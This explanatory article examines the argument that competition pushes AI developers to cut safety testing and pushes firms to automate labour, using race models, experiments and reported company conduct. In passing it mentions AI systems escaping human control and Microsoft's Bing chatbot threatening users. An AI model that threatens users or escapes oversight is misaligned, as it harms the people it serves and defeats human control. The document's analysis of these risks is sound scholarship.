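# How competition pushes companies to cut AI safety and automate labour, and how dependence on AI follows

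## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Much of its literature concerns the systems' abilities, their goals and how people might control them, but one argument concerns the companies that build and use AI. According to this argument, competition pushes AI developers to spend too little on safety and pushes companies in other industries to replace their workers with AI. The result could be mass unemployment and a society that cannot do without AI systems.

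*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sets out the whole argument in about two pages. It traces catastrophic risk from AI to four sources: people who misuse it, races to build and use it, accidents inside the organisations that run it, and systems that escape human control. The chapter on races has a military half, about states and weapons, and a corporate half, which contains the argument about companies.

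They grant that competition often gives consumers better products, but they worry about two features of markets. People who profit from an activity have reason to disregard the harm it does when that harm falls on others. Companies under intense competition also pay more attention to short-term gains than to long-term outcomes.

### Four claims

The argument breaks into four claims, any of which could be false:

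1. Competition makes AI developers (companies that build and sell advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) invest less in safety than they otherwise would.
2. Competition makes other companies replace employees with AI, including companies that would rather keep them.
3. The replacement goes so far, and creates so little new work for people, that mass unemployment follows.
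4. As people hand more and more tasks to AI, they become dependent on it: stopping would cost so much, or need skills so far lost, that it is no longer a practical choice.

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer spends on making a model less likely to cause harm. Testing before release takes up much of that time, so a developer that tests thoroughly releases later and loses customers to a less scrupulous rival. Hendrycks and colleagues expect even developers who want to take care to cut testing in response. Their AI example is Microsoft, which launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. A Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error"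 to worry just then about problems the company could fix later. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite older disasters that they blame on competitive pressure: the Ford Pinto, two Boeing crashes and the Bhopal gas leak. In the Microsoft episode, a bad result followed a hurried release, but this does not show that Microsoft would have tested for longer without a rival, and the claim depends on that. The claim also fails if buyers pay enough for safety, or accidents cost the developer enough, to make care profitable.

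To support the automation claim, they compare a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that keeps manual looms while everyone else installs industrial ones. Their reasoning shifts slightly, from arguing that companies gain an advantage by *replacing* employees to arguing that companies that do not *adopt* AI will lose out. A company can adopt AI and keep its staff, who then produce more. Whether it gains more by replacing staff than by assisting them depends on how well the AI works unsupervised and what it costs to check its work, and the answer may differ between a call centre and a law firm.

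People have long predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment, and so far those predictions have been premature. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1952 that machines would replace "more and more workers", but rich economies went on employing most of their working-age people for the next seventy years. They argue that earlier machines made human labour more productive, whereas a human-level AI system would be an agent in its own right, able by definition to do everything a person can. It could also work around the clock, run many copies of itself at once and process information much faster than a person. They say such systems could arrive soon, but give no date. The unemployment claim is therefore strongest for a technology that can do every job. If AI can do only some jobs, the effect depends on whether the remaining tasks employ enough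 people. If they do not, people without wages would depend on the owners of AI systems for a living.

On this account, people could also come to depend on the AI systems themselves, even if governments provided generously for everyone out of work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual slide in which society's problems become faster and more complex, people hand them to AI because that is convenient, and soon the only workable answer to the next problem is more AI. People then have little reason to learn how anything works, a condition the researchers call enfeeblement. The claim is false if people keep their skills in practice, or keep some way of doing without AI that doesn't cause too much hardship.

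Only some of the argument's claims depend on one another. The safety claim is not a premise of the automation claim, because companies could automate office work even if every AI developer were scrupulous about safety. Dependence does not require unemployment either, since staff who keep their jobs can still forget how to do them without AI. Convenience is the main cause of the slide into dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and competition contributes only where a company that does without AI would lose to one that uses it. Refuting the unemployment claim therefore refutes only one of the four claims.

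### Two competitions

The argument also joins two kinds of competition that take place in different markets. AI developers compete to build and sell models. Adopters, the companies that use AI in their own business, compete in fields such as insurance, retail, haulage or law. The concern about the few leading developers is that an accident or misuse could harm anyone, while the concern about the many adopters is that people will lose their jobs.

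A finding about rivalry among developers need not hold for rivalry among adopters. If developers cut their testing time whenever a rival announces a release, it does not follow that insurers will dismiss their claims handlers. Rivalry among adopters could even favour safety. A hospital that fears lawsuits and losing patients to a competitor has good reason to buy the better-tested model.

The two markets affect each other, most directly through price. When developers undercut each other, automation becomes cheaper for adopters. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recent growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second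 and third quarters of 2026, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason.

An AI developer can also be an adopter, using its own systems to automate its research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Automating research this way might compress decades of progress into months. It might also worsen the neglect of safety, because the people responsible for managing the risks would have only those months to keep up.

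### A two-firm example

Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "classic game-theoretic dilemmas", in which each party's incentives conflict with what would make everyone better off. They do not work through one, but a small example with invented numbers can show the structure.

Two AI developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each chooses to be careful, and test the model fully, or fast, and skip most of the testing. Neither knows what the other will choose. All sums are in some unit of profit, say $100 million:

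- The market is worth 12. If both firms make the same choice they release together and get 6 each. If only one goes fast, it arrives first and takes 10, leaving 2.
- Full testing costs 1.
- Each fast release carries some chance of an accident. The expected cost (probability times damage) is 2 for the firm that released the model and another 2 for its rival, because a scandal frightens customers away from AI in general.

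The table gives the resulting profits, A's first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| **A is fast** | 8, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 5 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns −1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Being fast earns A 3 more in either case, so it is a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice for a player whatever the others do. B has the same payoffs, so both go fast and earn 2 each, though each would have earned 5 if both had been careful.

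The outcome is also stable, because if A alone turned careful, its profit would fall from 2 to −1. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which each player's dominant strategy leads to a result that is worse for both than another available result. The name comes from a story about two suspects. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent. A promise between A and B would not help much, since each would still gain 3 by breaking it. A law that forced both to test would raise each company's profit from 2 to 5.

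An *externality* is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to someone other than the person who makes it. When A switches from careful to fast, it gains 3 and B loses 6. Of B's loss, 4 is sales that move to A, which is not an overall loss, and the other 2 is damage from A's possible accident. People outside both firms may also suffer losses, which are not in the table. For real AI developers, those losses could be the largest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

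In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor lowers its standards to keep up with the others, until all are worse off than if none had. The example becomes such a race if the firms can choose any length of testing from twelve weeks down to none, and each can see what the other is doing. A cuts a week to get ahead, B cuts two, and so on.

It helps to see exactly where competition enters. Write *L* for the sales a firm wins by being first (4 here), *t* for the cost of testing (1), *h* for the expected cost of its own accident (2) and *e* for the expected cost to it of its rival's accident (2). Going fast is the dominant strategy when

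*L* + *t* > *h*

and both firms end up worse off for it when

*h* + *e* > *t*.

The lead *L* does not appear in the second condition because one firm's gain from it is the other's loss. If being first brought no extra sales, *L* would be 0, and both firms would test, since testing costs 1 and saves 2. So competition is what undercuts safety in this example. But if testing cost 3, both firms would skip it even with no lead to win, because neither counts the damage to the other (an externality). Low safety spending at an AI developer is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that competition caused it.

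If the courts made a developer pay for the harm its model does to the public, the expected cost of its own accident in the original example would rise from 2 to 6, with the other numbers unchanged.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, −1 | −2, −2 |

Careful is now the dominant strategy: 5 beats 4, and −1 beats −2. The two firms are competing as hard as before, for the same customers, and both test. Customers could bring about the same change without any court. If they distrusted untested models so much that arriving first won a firm less than 1 in extra sales, care would pay with the original accident costs. Competition pushes companies towards whatever pays, and the dispute over the safety claim is largely a dispute about how big *L*, *t* and *h* are in the real industry. (One could relabel the choices "keep staff" and "automate"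 and apply the table to adopters, but the numbers would have to come from wages and sales, and they might fall in a quite different order.)

The payoffs also assume that companies care only about profit, but some companies have wider legal duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated public purpose. This duty could lead the company to consider outsiders' losses, though it doesn't specify how much weight to give them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work unilaterally. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic's business will lose to rivals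 unless it achieves AI that improves itself, which would mean that *L* in the example is very large.

### The stakes in late 2026

AI developers have gone furthest in automating their own work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). In June, Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026) had put the share of production code at 80%. The share is much lower for research. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by the company's own measure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). These are shares of tasks, so a company can automate nine tenths of its programming and still employ its programmers to do other work.

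The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population did, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. OpenAI alone had over 100 million paying users by the autumn, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). These figures measure use rather than dependence, since a person who uses a chatbot every week may be perfectly able to stop.

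The sums are large and mostly already committed. Dina reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic took in about $17 billion, but the gap between the two looks wider than it is, because Anthropic's revenue includes what customers pay for its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI leaves out the part that its partners keep from some of these sales. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme, its profit margin was 15%, against OpenAI's adjusted margin of −109%. OpenAI's growth then stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was unchanged over two months and its quarterly performance was nearly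 20% below its own projections.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan's account of its third quarter. With obligations on that scale, it needs its sales to keep growing, and delaying a model by a few months could cost it a great deal. But it has enough money to pay for a lot of testing. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its stock market flotation in November raised a record $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If competition holds back its safety work, the likelier reason is that testing takes time while rivals release their models.

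## Why rival AI developers underinvest in safety

In the two-firm example, a developer skipped its tests because being first won it enough sales. Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of that race. In most of them, speed is rewarded, safety work slows developers down, and a disaster hurts everyone. The models reach different conclusions about what happens when rivals can see each other's progress, and about whether a large enough danger would make developers stop. None uses data on how AI developers behave. Their results follow from assumptions that need as much checking as the results themselves.

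### A race with a finishing line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which many later models refer to, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete ones. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If it is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

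A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A company that cares only about profit and expects to earn nothing if it comes second has an enmity of 1, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity, since it only matters who won if the AI works. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added *ε* to its own risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

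safety = *µ* / (enmity × *n*),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams each settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the enmity is only 0.5, two teams take complete precautions and five run a 60% risk. A larger *µ* means that skill counts for more and skimping for less, and it lowers the risk in every version of the model.

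Knowledge of capabilities makes things worse. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give for *µ* = 2 and full enmity.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions, while a team with no information has to act on the average case. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner in a large field is seldom weak. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

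The information result concerns knowledge of how far along a rival is. It complicates the case for more openness among AI developers, but a developer could publish its test results and safety procedures without revealing its progress, and the model does not cover the effects of publishing them.

The model assumes a single race with a definite end, after which nothing the losers do matters. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the race may instead be perpetual, with companies continually trying to stay ahead. They expect companies to face pressure to cut safety if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are competing for the lead, and no company has an entrenched lead yet. A company far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed.

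Being first may not bring an overall advantage. Patents, secrecy, scarce chips and the difficulty of switching products all favour the company that arrives early. But a latecomer can learn from the leader's research, see what customers buy and wait until the regulations are clear. Some scholars think latecomers often do better on balance. If that is true of AI, the pressure to cut safety is weak.

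Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this, but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They argue that cooperation is easier when rivals trust each other, when everyone gains a lot from it and loses a lot without it, and when nobody can gain much by cheating or lose much by being cheated. In the two-firm example, both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated are large, since a fast firm with a careful rival earned 8 and the careful rival earned −1.

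### The hurdle for one more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster competition would make developers go during a "takeoff period". This period begins when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when a model outperforms human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, three developers each put 5% of their computing power into safety research, divide the rest between capability research and serving customers, and choose how fast to go. Much of the safety gain comes from taking longer, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and protects every later, stronger model. Delay also means people spend more months living with dangerous systems, but with Gan's numbers the extra knowledge matters more.

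The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

Suppose one of *N* developers is deciding whether to arrive a month later. If the whole industry took the extra month, cumulative hazard would fall by *V*.

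- **What the delay gains.** If only this developer slows down, the cumulative hazard falls by *V*/*N*, because each developer's models carry an equal part of the danger. The fall protects every developer's business, but this one counts only the benefit to its own. Gan calls the part it ignores the hazard externality.
- **What the delay costs in time.** The developer's payoff comes a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate.
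- **What the delay costs in the contest.** Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, against any one rival, by e^*κ*. If the prize makes up a share *π* of everything the developers stand to gain, losing a month costs *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

The developer accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

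*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule delayed every developer by a month, nobody's odds would change and the whole fall in hazard would count, so the hurdle would be just *r*.

With *N* = 3 and *r* = 0.25% a month, *Nr* is 0.75%, and with *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the contest adds 7.5%. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the reduction required under a common rule. Because each further month of delay improves safety by less, racing developers stop delaying while another month would still improve it a great deal. A common rule would extend the delay until another month improved safety by almost nothing.

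| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds** | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **Separate decisions, but speed wins no prize** | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | about 6% |

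The figures in the top row are inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, taken from a worked example. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, the discount rate and the prize's share of the value, then picks the *κ* that makes racing developers choose 50%. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the remainder left unexplained by the other factors. Gan has not measured how much customers reward an early arrival. The calculation shows only that if developers race this hard despite this much danger, impatience and the externality cannot account for it.

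The share of the gap between racing and a common rule that is attributed to the contest also depends on the order in which the contest and the externality are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The average is 65%, but it drops to 44% if the danger at full speed is 25%. If the danger is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure the model requires, but the baseline is still at the pessimistic end.

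The common rule, under which the period lasts 69 months rather than 18, comes close to a ban on capability research. Progress continues at a research share of 0.06% only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, which multiplies it almost 2,900 times over 69 months. It is hard to see who would pay for all those chips while the models barely improved. A more modest rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

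In this model, requiring developers to spend more on safety leaves much of the danger in place if they keep racing. If every developer had to give 25% of its computing power to safety, racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, and the danger would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race. A developer can therefore meet a demanding safety budget and still underinvest, because the time it saves by racing would have done more for safety.

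Competition may also undermine developers' knowledge of how dangerous their systems are, which Gan's model assumes they have. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that tests can only establish a minimum level of danger, so developers who test inadequately underestimate the danger and are slow to notice when a model crosses a threshold. They name rivalry between developers as one cause of inadequate testing, either because nobody pays for better tests or because nobody acts on the results.

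### More rivals, and bigger disasters

Both Gan's model and the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' become more dangerous as the field grows. In Gan's, two developers would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and run a 53% risk, while four would spend 95% and run an 81% risk. Each newcomer brings its own computing power and adds a rival whose prize the others can take. (If each newcomer also adds its own danger, developers may respond by slowing down, though the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.)

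In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result. Their firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, which increases the danger. The result holds under different assumptions, which is some reason to believe it. But all these models include a large prize for being first, and in Gan's model the effect would be much weaker without it. A fourth developer raises the hurdle in that model from 8.3% to 10.6% a month, but without a prize for speed the rise would be only from 0.75% to 1%.

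More money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at a critical market size. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that when there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms have room to pursue safety along with new capabilities. Above the critical size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions. It would also give them a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.

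*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a developer choosing whether to deploy before its rival. If it deploys first, it has a chance at the prize and some chance of a ruinous accident. If it waits, its rival deploys, and it gets no prize but faces the same chance of ruin. Because the risk of ruin is the same either way, it does not affect the choice, so in Tan's model even a catastrophe of unlimited severity deters no developer from deploying. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of cases in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

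The cancellation depends on the assumption that one developer's caution doesn't change the odds of catastrophe for everyone, which other modellers reject. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down does make a catastrophe less likely, so the danger restrains it, but not enough. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh that Gan summarises, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Tan's picture is roughly right if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system anyway, since caution then achieves little, but it is wrong if each developer's systems carry their own separate danger.

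The models also differ on how rivals respond to caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a firm credibly commits to more safety, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and with the baseline numbers they don't respond at all. They do respond somewhat to a large slowdown. If one developer alone dropped to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals would go from 50% to 35%, and the danger would fall from 75% to 57%.

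Gan finds one solution that needs no speed limit. If every developer published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer would take full account of the danger its work added to. The industry would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This does not contradict the warning about information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because teams in that model learn how far along a rival is but cannot use its findings. In practice, developers would publish late and withhold some work, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

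### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this kind of race on people. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

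The three groups faced quite different payoffs. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would each expect 59 points. Two who were always unsafe would each expect about 61 under the 10% ceiling, 27 under the 60% ceiling and 7 under the 90% ceiling. Unsafe play therefore didn't lower the pair's expected score in the 10% group, so those players hardly faced a dilemma. Even under the 90% ceiling, a player could beat a rival who stayed safe throughout by being unsafe in just one round, at a 10% risk of losing everything.

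Before collecting data, the researchers had registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither. (They added the 10% group later, because their theoretical model implied that a lower ceiling would make more difference.)

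The results that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The strongest pattern was that players imitated their rivals, which is consistent with a race to the bottom. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead was associated with less unsafe play, but the association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Players were also not randomly assigned to be ahead or behind, and those who fell behind had mostly been playing more safely, so cause and effect are difficult to separate.

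A larger problem is that every participant had a rival. The experiment had no group that developed the technology alone, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less safe, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Reckless players also endangered only their own points, whereas people worry about AI largely because it could harm others.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models. Depending on the model, 17% to 83% of choices in the first five rounds were unsafe, compared with 56% for people. Each model varied less from game to game than people did. The researchers checked one model closely and found that it could recite the rules almost perfectly but usually lost track of the state of the race.

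### Customers who pay for safety

These models leave out the customers that real developers have to sell to. Askell and colleagues describe how an ordinary market rewards care. If buyers can tell which products are safe, they pay less for dangerous ones or avoid them. A company that causes an accident also loses its reputation and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a selfish reason to test its products.

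They doubt that this works well enough for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a large neural network any more than airline passengers can inspect the software that flies the plane. Many of the people an AI system might harm are not buyers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm even though they never used the product. It adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, spread over many people or difficult to trace.

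Businesses and governments are better placed than individuals to demand proof. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they increasingly want stronger security guarantees before they use AI for sensitive work. Confidential computing is one product that meets this demand. It uses special hardware to let customers verify that only approved software can process their data and that even the cloud provider's administrators cannot see it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to stand out from competitors.

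Competition for customers can raise safety standards, but mainly those that protect the customer. A bank will pay to keep its records secret, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is unlikely to help a stranger make a weapon. Advertising is also weak evidence of how much a developer spends on safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the business customers in more detail. One developer sells a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then pay for further safety training of its own.

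An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. But competition also leaves each agency with fewer sales to protect, so adding competitors can reduce what each one spends on safety. If the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each one's incentive to prevent accidents is 1.3 times the level that would maximise joint profit when there are two agencies, and 2.3 times when there are five. The incentive itself, however, is about a third smaller with five agencies than with two.

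The developer may spend too little on safety because its safety work benefits every agency, while it recovers only the share of the gain it can win in each negotiation. The agencies together would pay for more, but each bargains alone. In the model, fines for accidents or a mandatory safety minimum would raise this investment. They would also cut profits, and if they were strict enough, the agencies might stop using the AI or the developer might leave the market.

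None of this refutes the race models. The main version of Tsoy's model has only one developer, so it cannot capture harm from rivalry between developers, and it covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It does show that competition among adopters can favour safety when the adopter bears the losses from an accident. Armstrong, Gan and the others deal with rare disasters that affect everybody, which no customer could avoid by choosing a different supplier.

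### Liability and insurance

Courts could give developers some of the incentive for safety that customers don't. In the two-firm example, making a developer pay for harm to the public was enough to make both firms test. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which covers AI legal help, describes two obstacles to this. Providers often limit their liability in their terms of service. Also, a company that cannot pay for all the damage it might do has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what its assets would cover, a point the legal scholar Steven Shavell made about accidents in general.

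Many providers of AI legal services are young companies with little money, so they reach that limit quickly. The leading AI developers can pay much more. Anthropic, for example, has well over $100 billion in cash, investments and credit. It could pay for almost any ordinary accident, so the threat of a lawsuit should influence how it tests for such accidents. But even that sum would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. The developer would also lose its whole business, leaving nothing more for a court to take, and in Gan's model it already takes that loss into account.

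This also limits Tan's remedy. Tan calculates that developers would stop deploying at an expected loss if each faced a private penalty of twice the cost of ruin, or if the winner had to share enough of the prize. No company could pay such a penalty after an accident of that kind, but Tan argues that the threat would still deter developers because they cannot know beforehand whether an accident would be survivable. Sharing the prize avoids this problem because the winner would pay out of its gains, and it also reduces the reward for being first.

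Another possibility is to make developers pay in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes a case for requiring them to carry catastrophe insurance, with insurers insisting on a minimum of precautions. A developer can ignore the prospect of a judgment larger than its assets, but it would have to pay a premium every year. The premium only rewards care if careful developers pay less, and *Operational Agency* notes that insurers need structured information about how each system behaves and what protects it to set premiums that way. Insurers learned to price cyberattack coverage from a long run of claims, but they have no claims from AI catastrophes to learn from.

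## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

The race models predict that a developer will cut precautions when a rival is close. Testing this against a real company requires knowing what the company promised or used to do, what it did instead, and whether a rival was the reason. The promises and some of the conduct are public, but evidence of motive comes mostly from unnamed insiders, former employees and company announcements.

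### Quick launches and shorter tests

An executive's email about fixing problems later is unusually direct evidence of Microsoft's motive in launching its Bing chatbot in February 2023. After the chatbot made threats in long conversations, Microsoft responded quickly, limiting conversations to five turns ten days after the launch. Fixing problems after launch works tolerably well when a chatbot is rude, but not when the harm is irreversible.

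In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. The team was to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed insiders, that the team had never received close to that amount. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The link to competition is indirect, because a company without rivals would also have to divide its computing power between alignment and products.

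Reports of shortened testing link it more directly to competition. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fitted the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to examine a later model, o3, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. Its sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, and a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual tests would. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, and a week-long test could easily miss such abilities.

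Anthropic (2026) reports smaller lapses in its public log of policy changes. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy, and some of the tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the shorter one encouraged rushed work. It does not mention rivals as a cause.

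Spending and staffing would be better measures than days, but there are no public, comparable figures over time for the share of money, staff or computing power that each developer gives to safety. One of the isolated figures available is from 2025, when Anthropic expected that protecting its models from most thieves would take roughly 5–10% of its employees. That forecast covered only security work, and without figures for earlier years it cannot show whether competition has reduced the share.

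Independent ratings cover more companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, asks outside experts to grade developers on safety. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. The companies behind the leaders did worst, as one would expect if trailing firms skimp on safety to catch up. But the leaders also have more staff to write the safety documents that graders read, and the grades only compare companies with each other, so they don't show how any company would behave without rivals.

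### Permission to respond to a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes competition into account. The company commits not to release a model whose dangerous abilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

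When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

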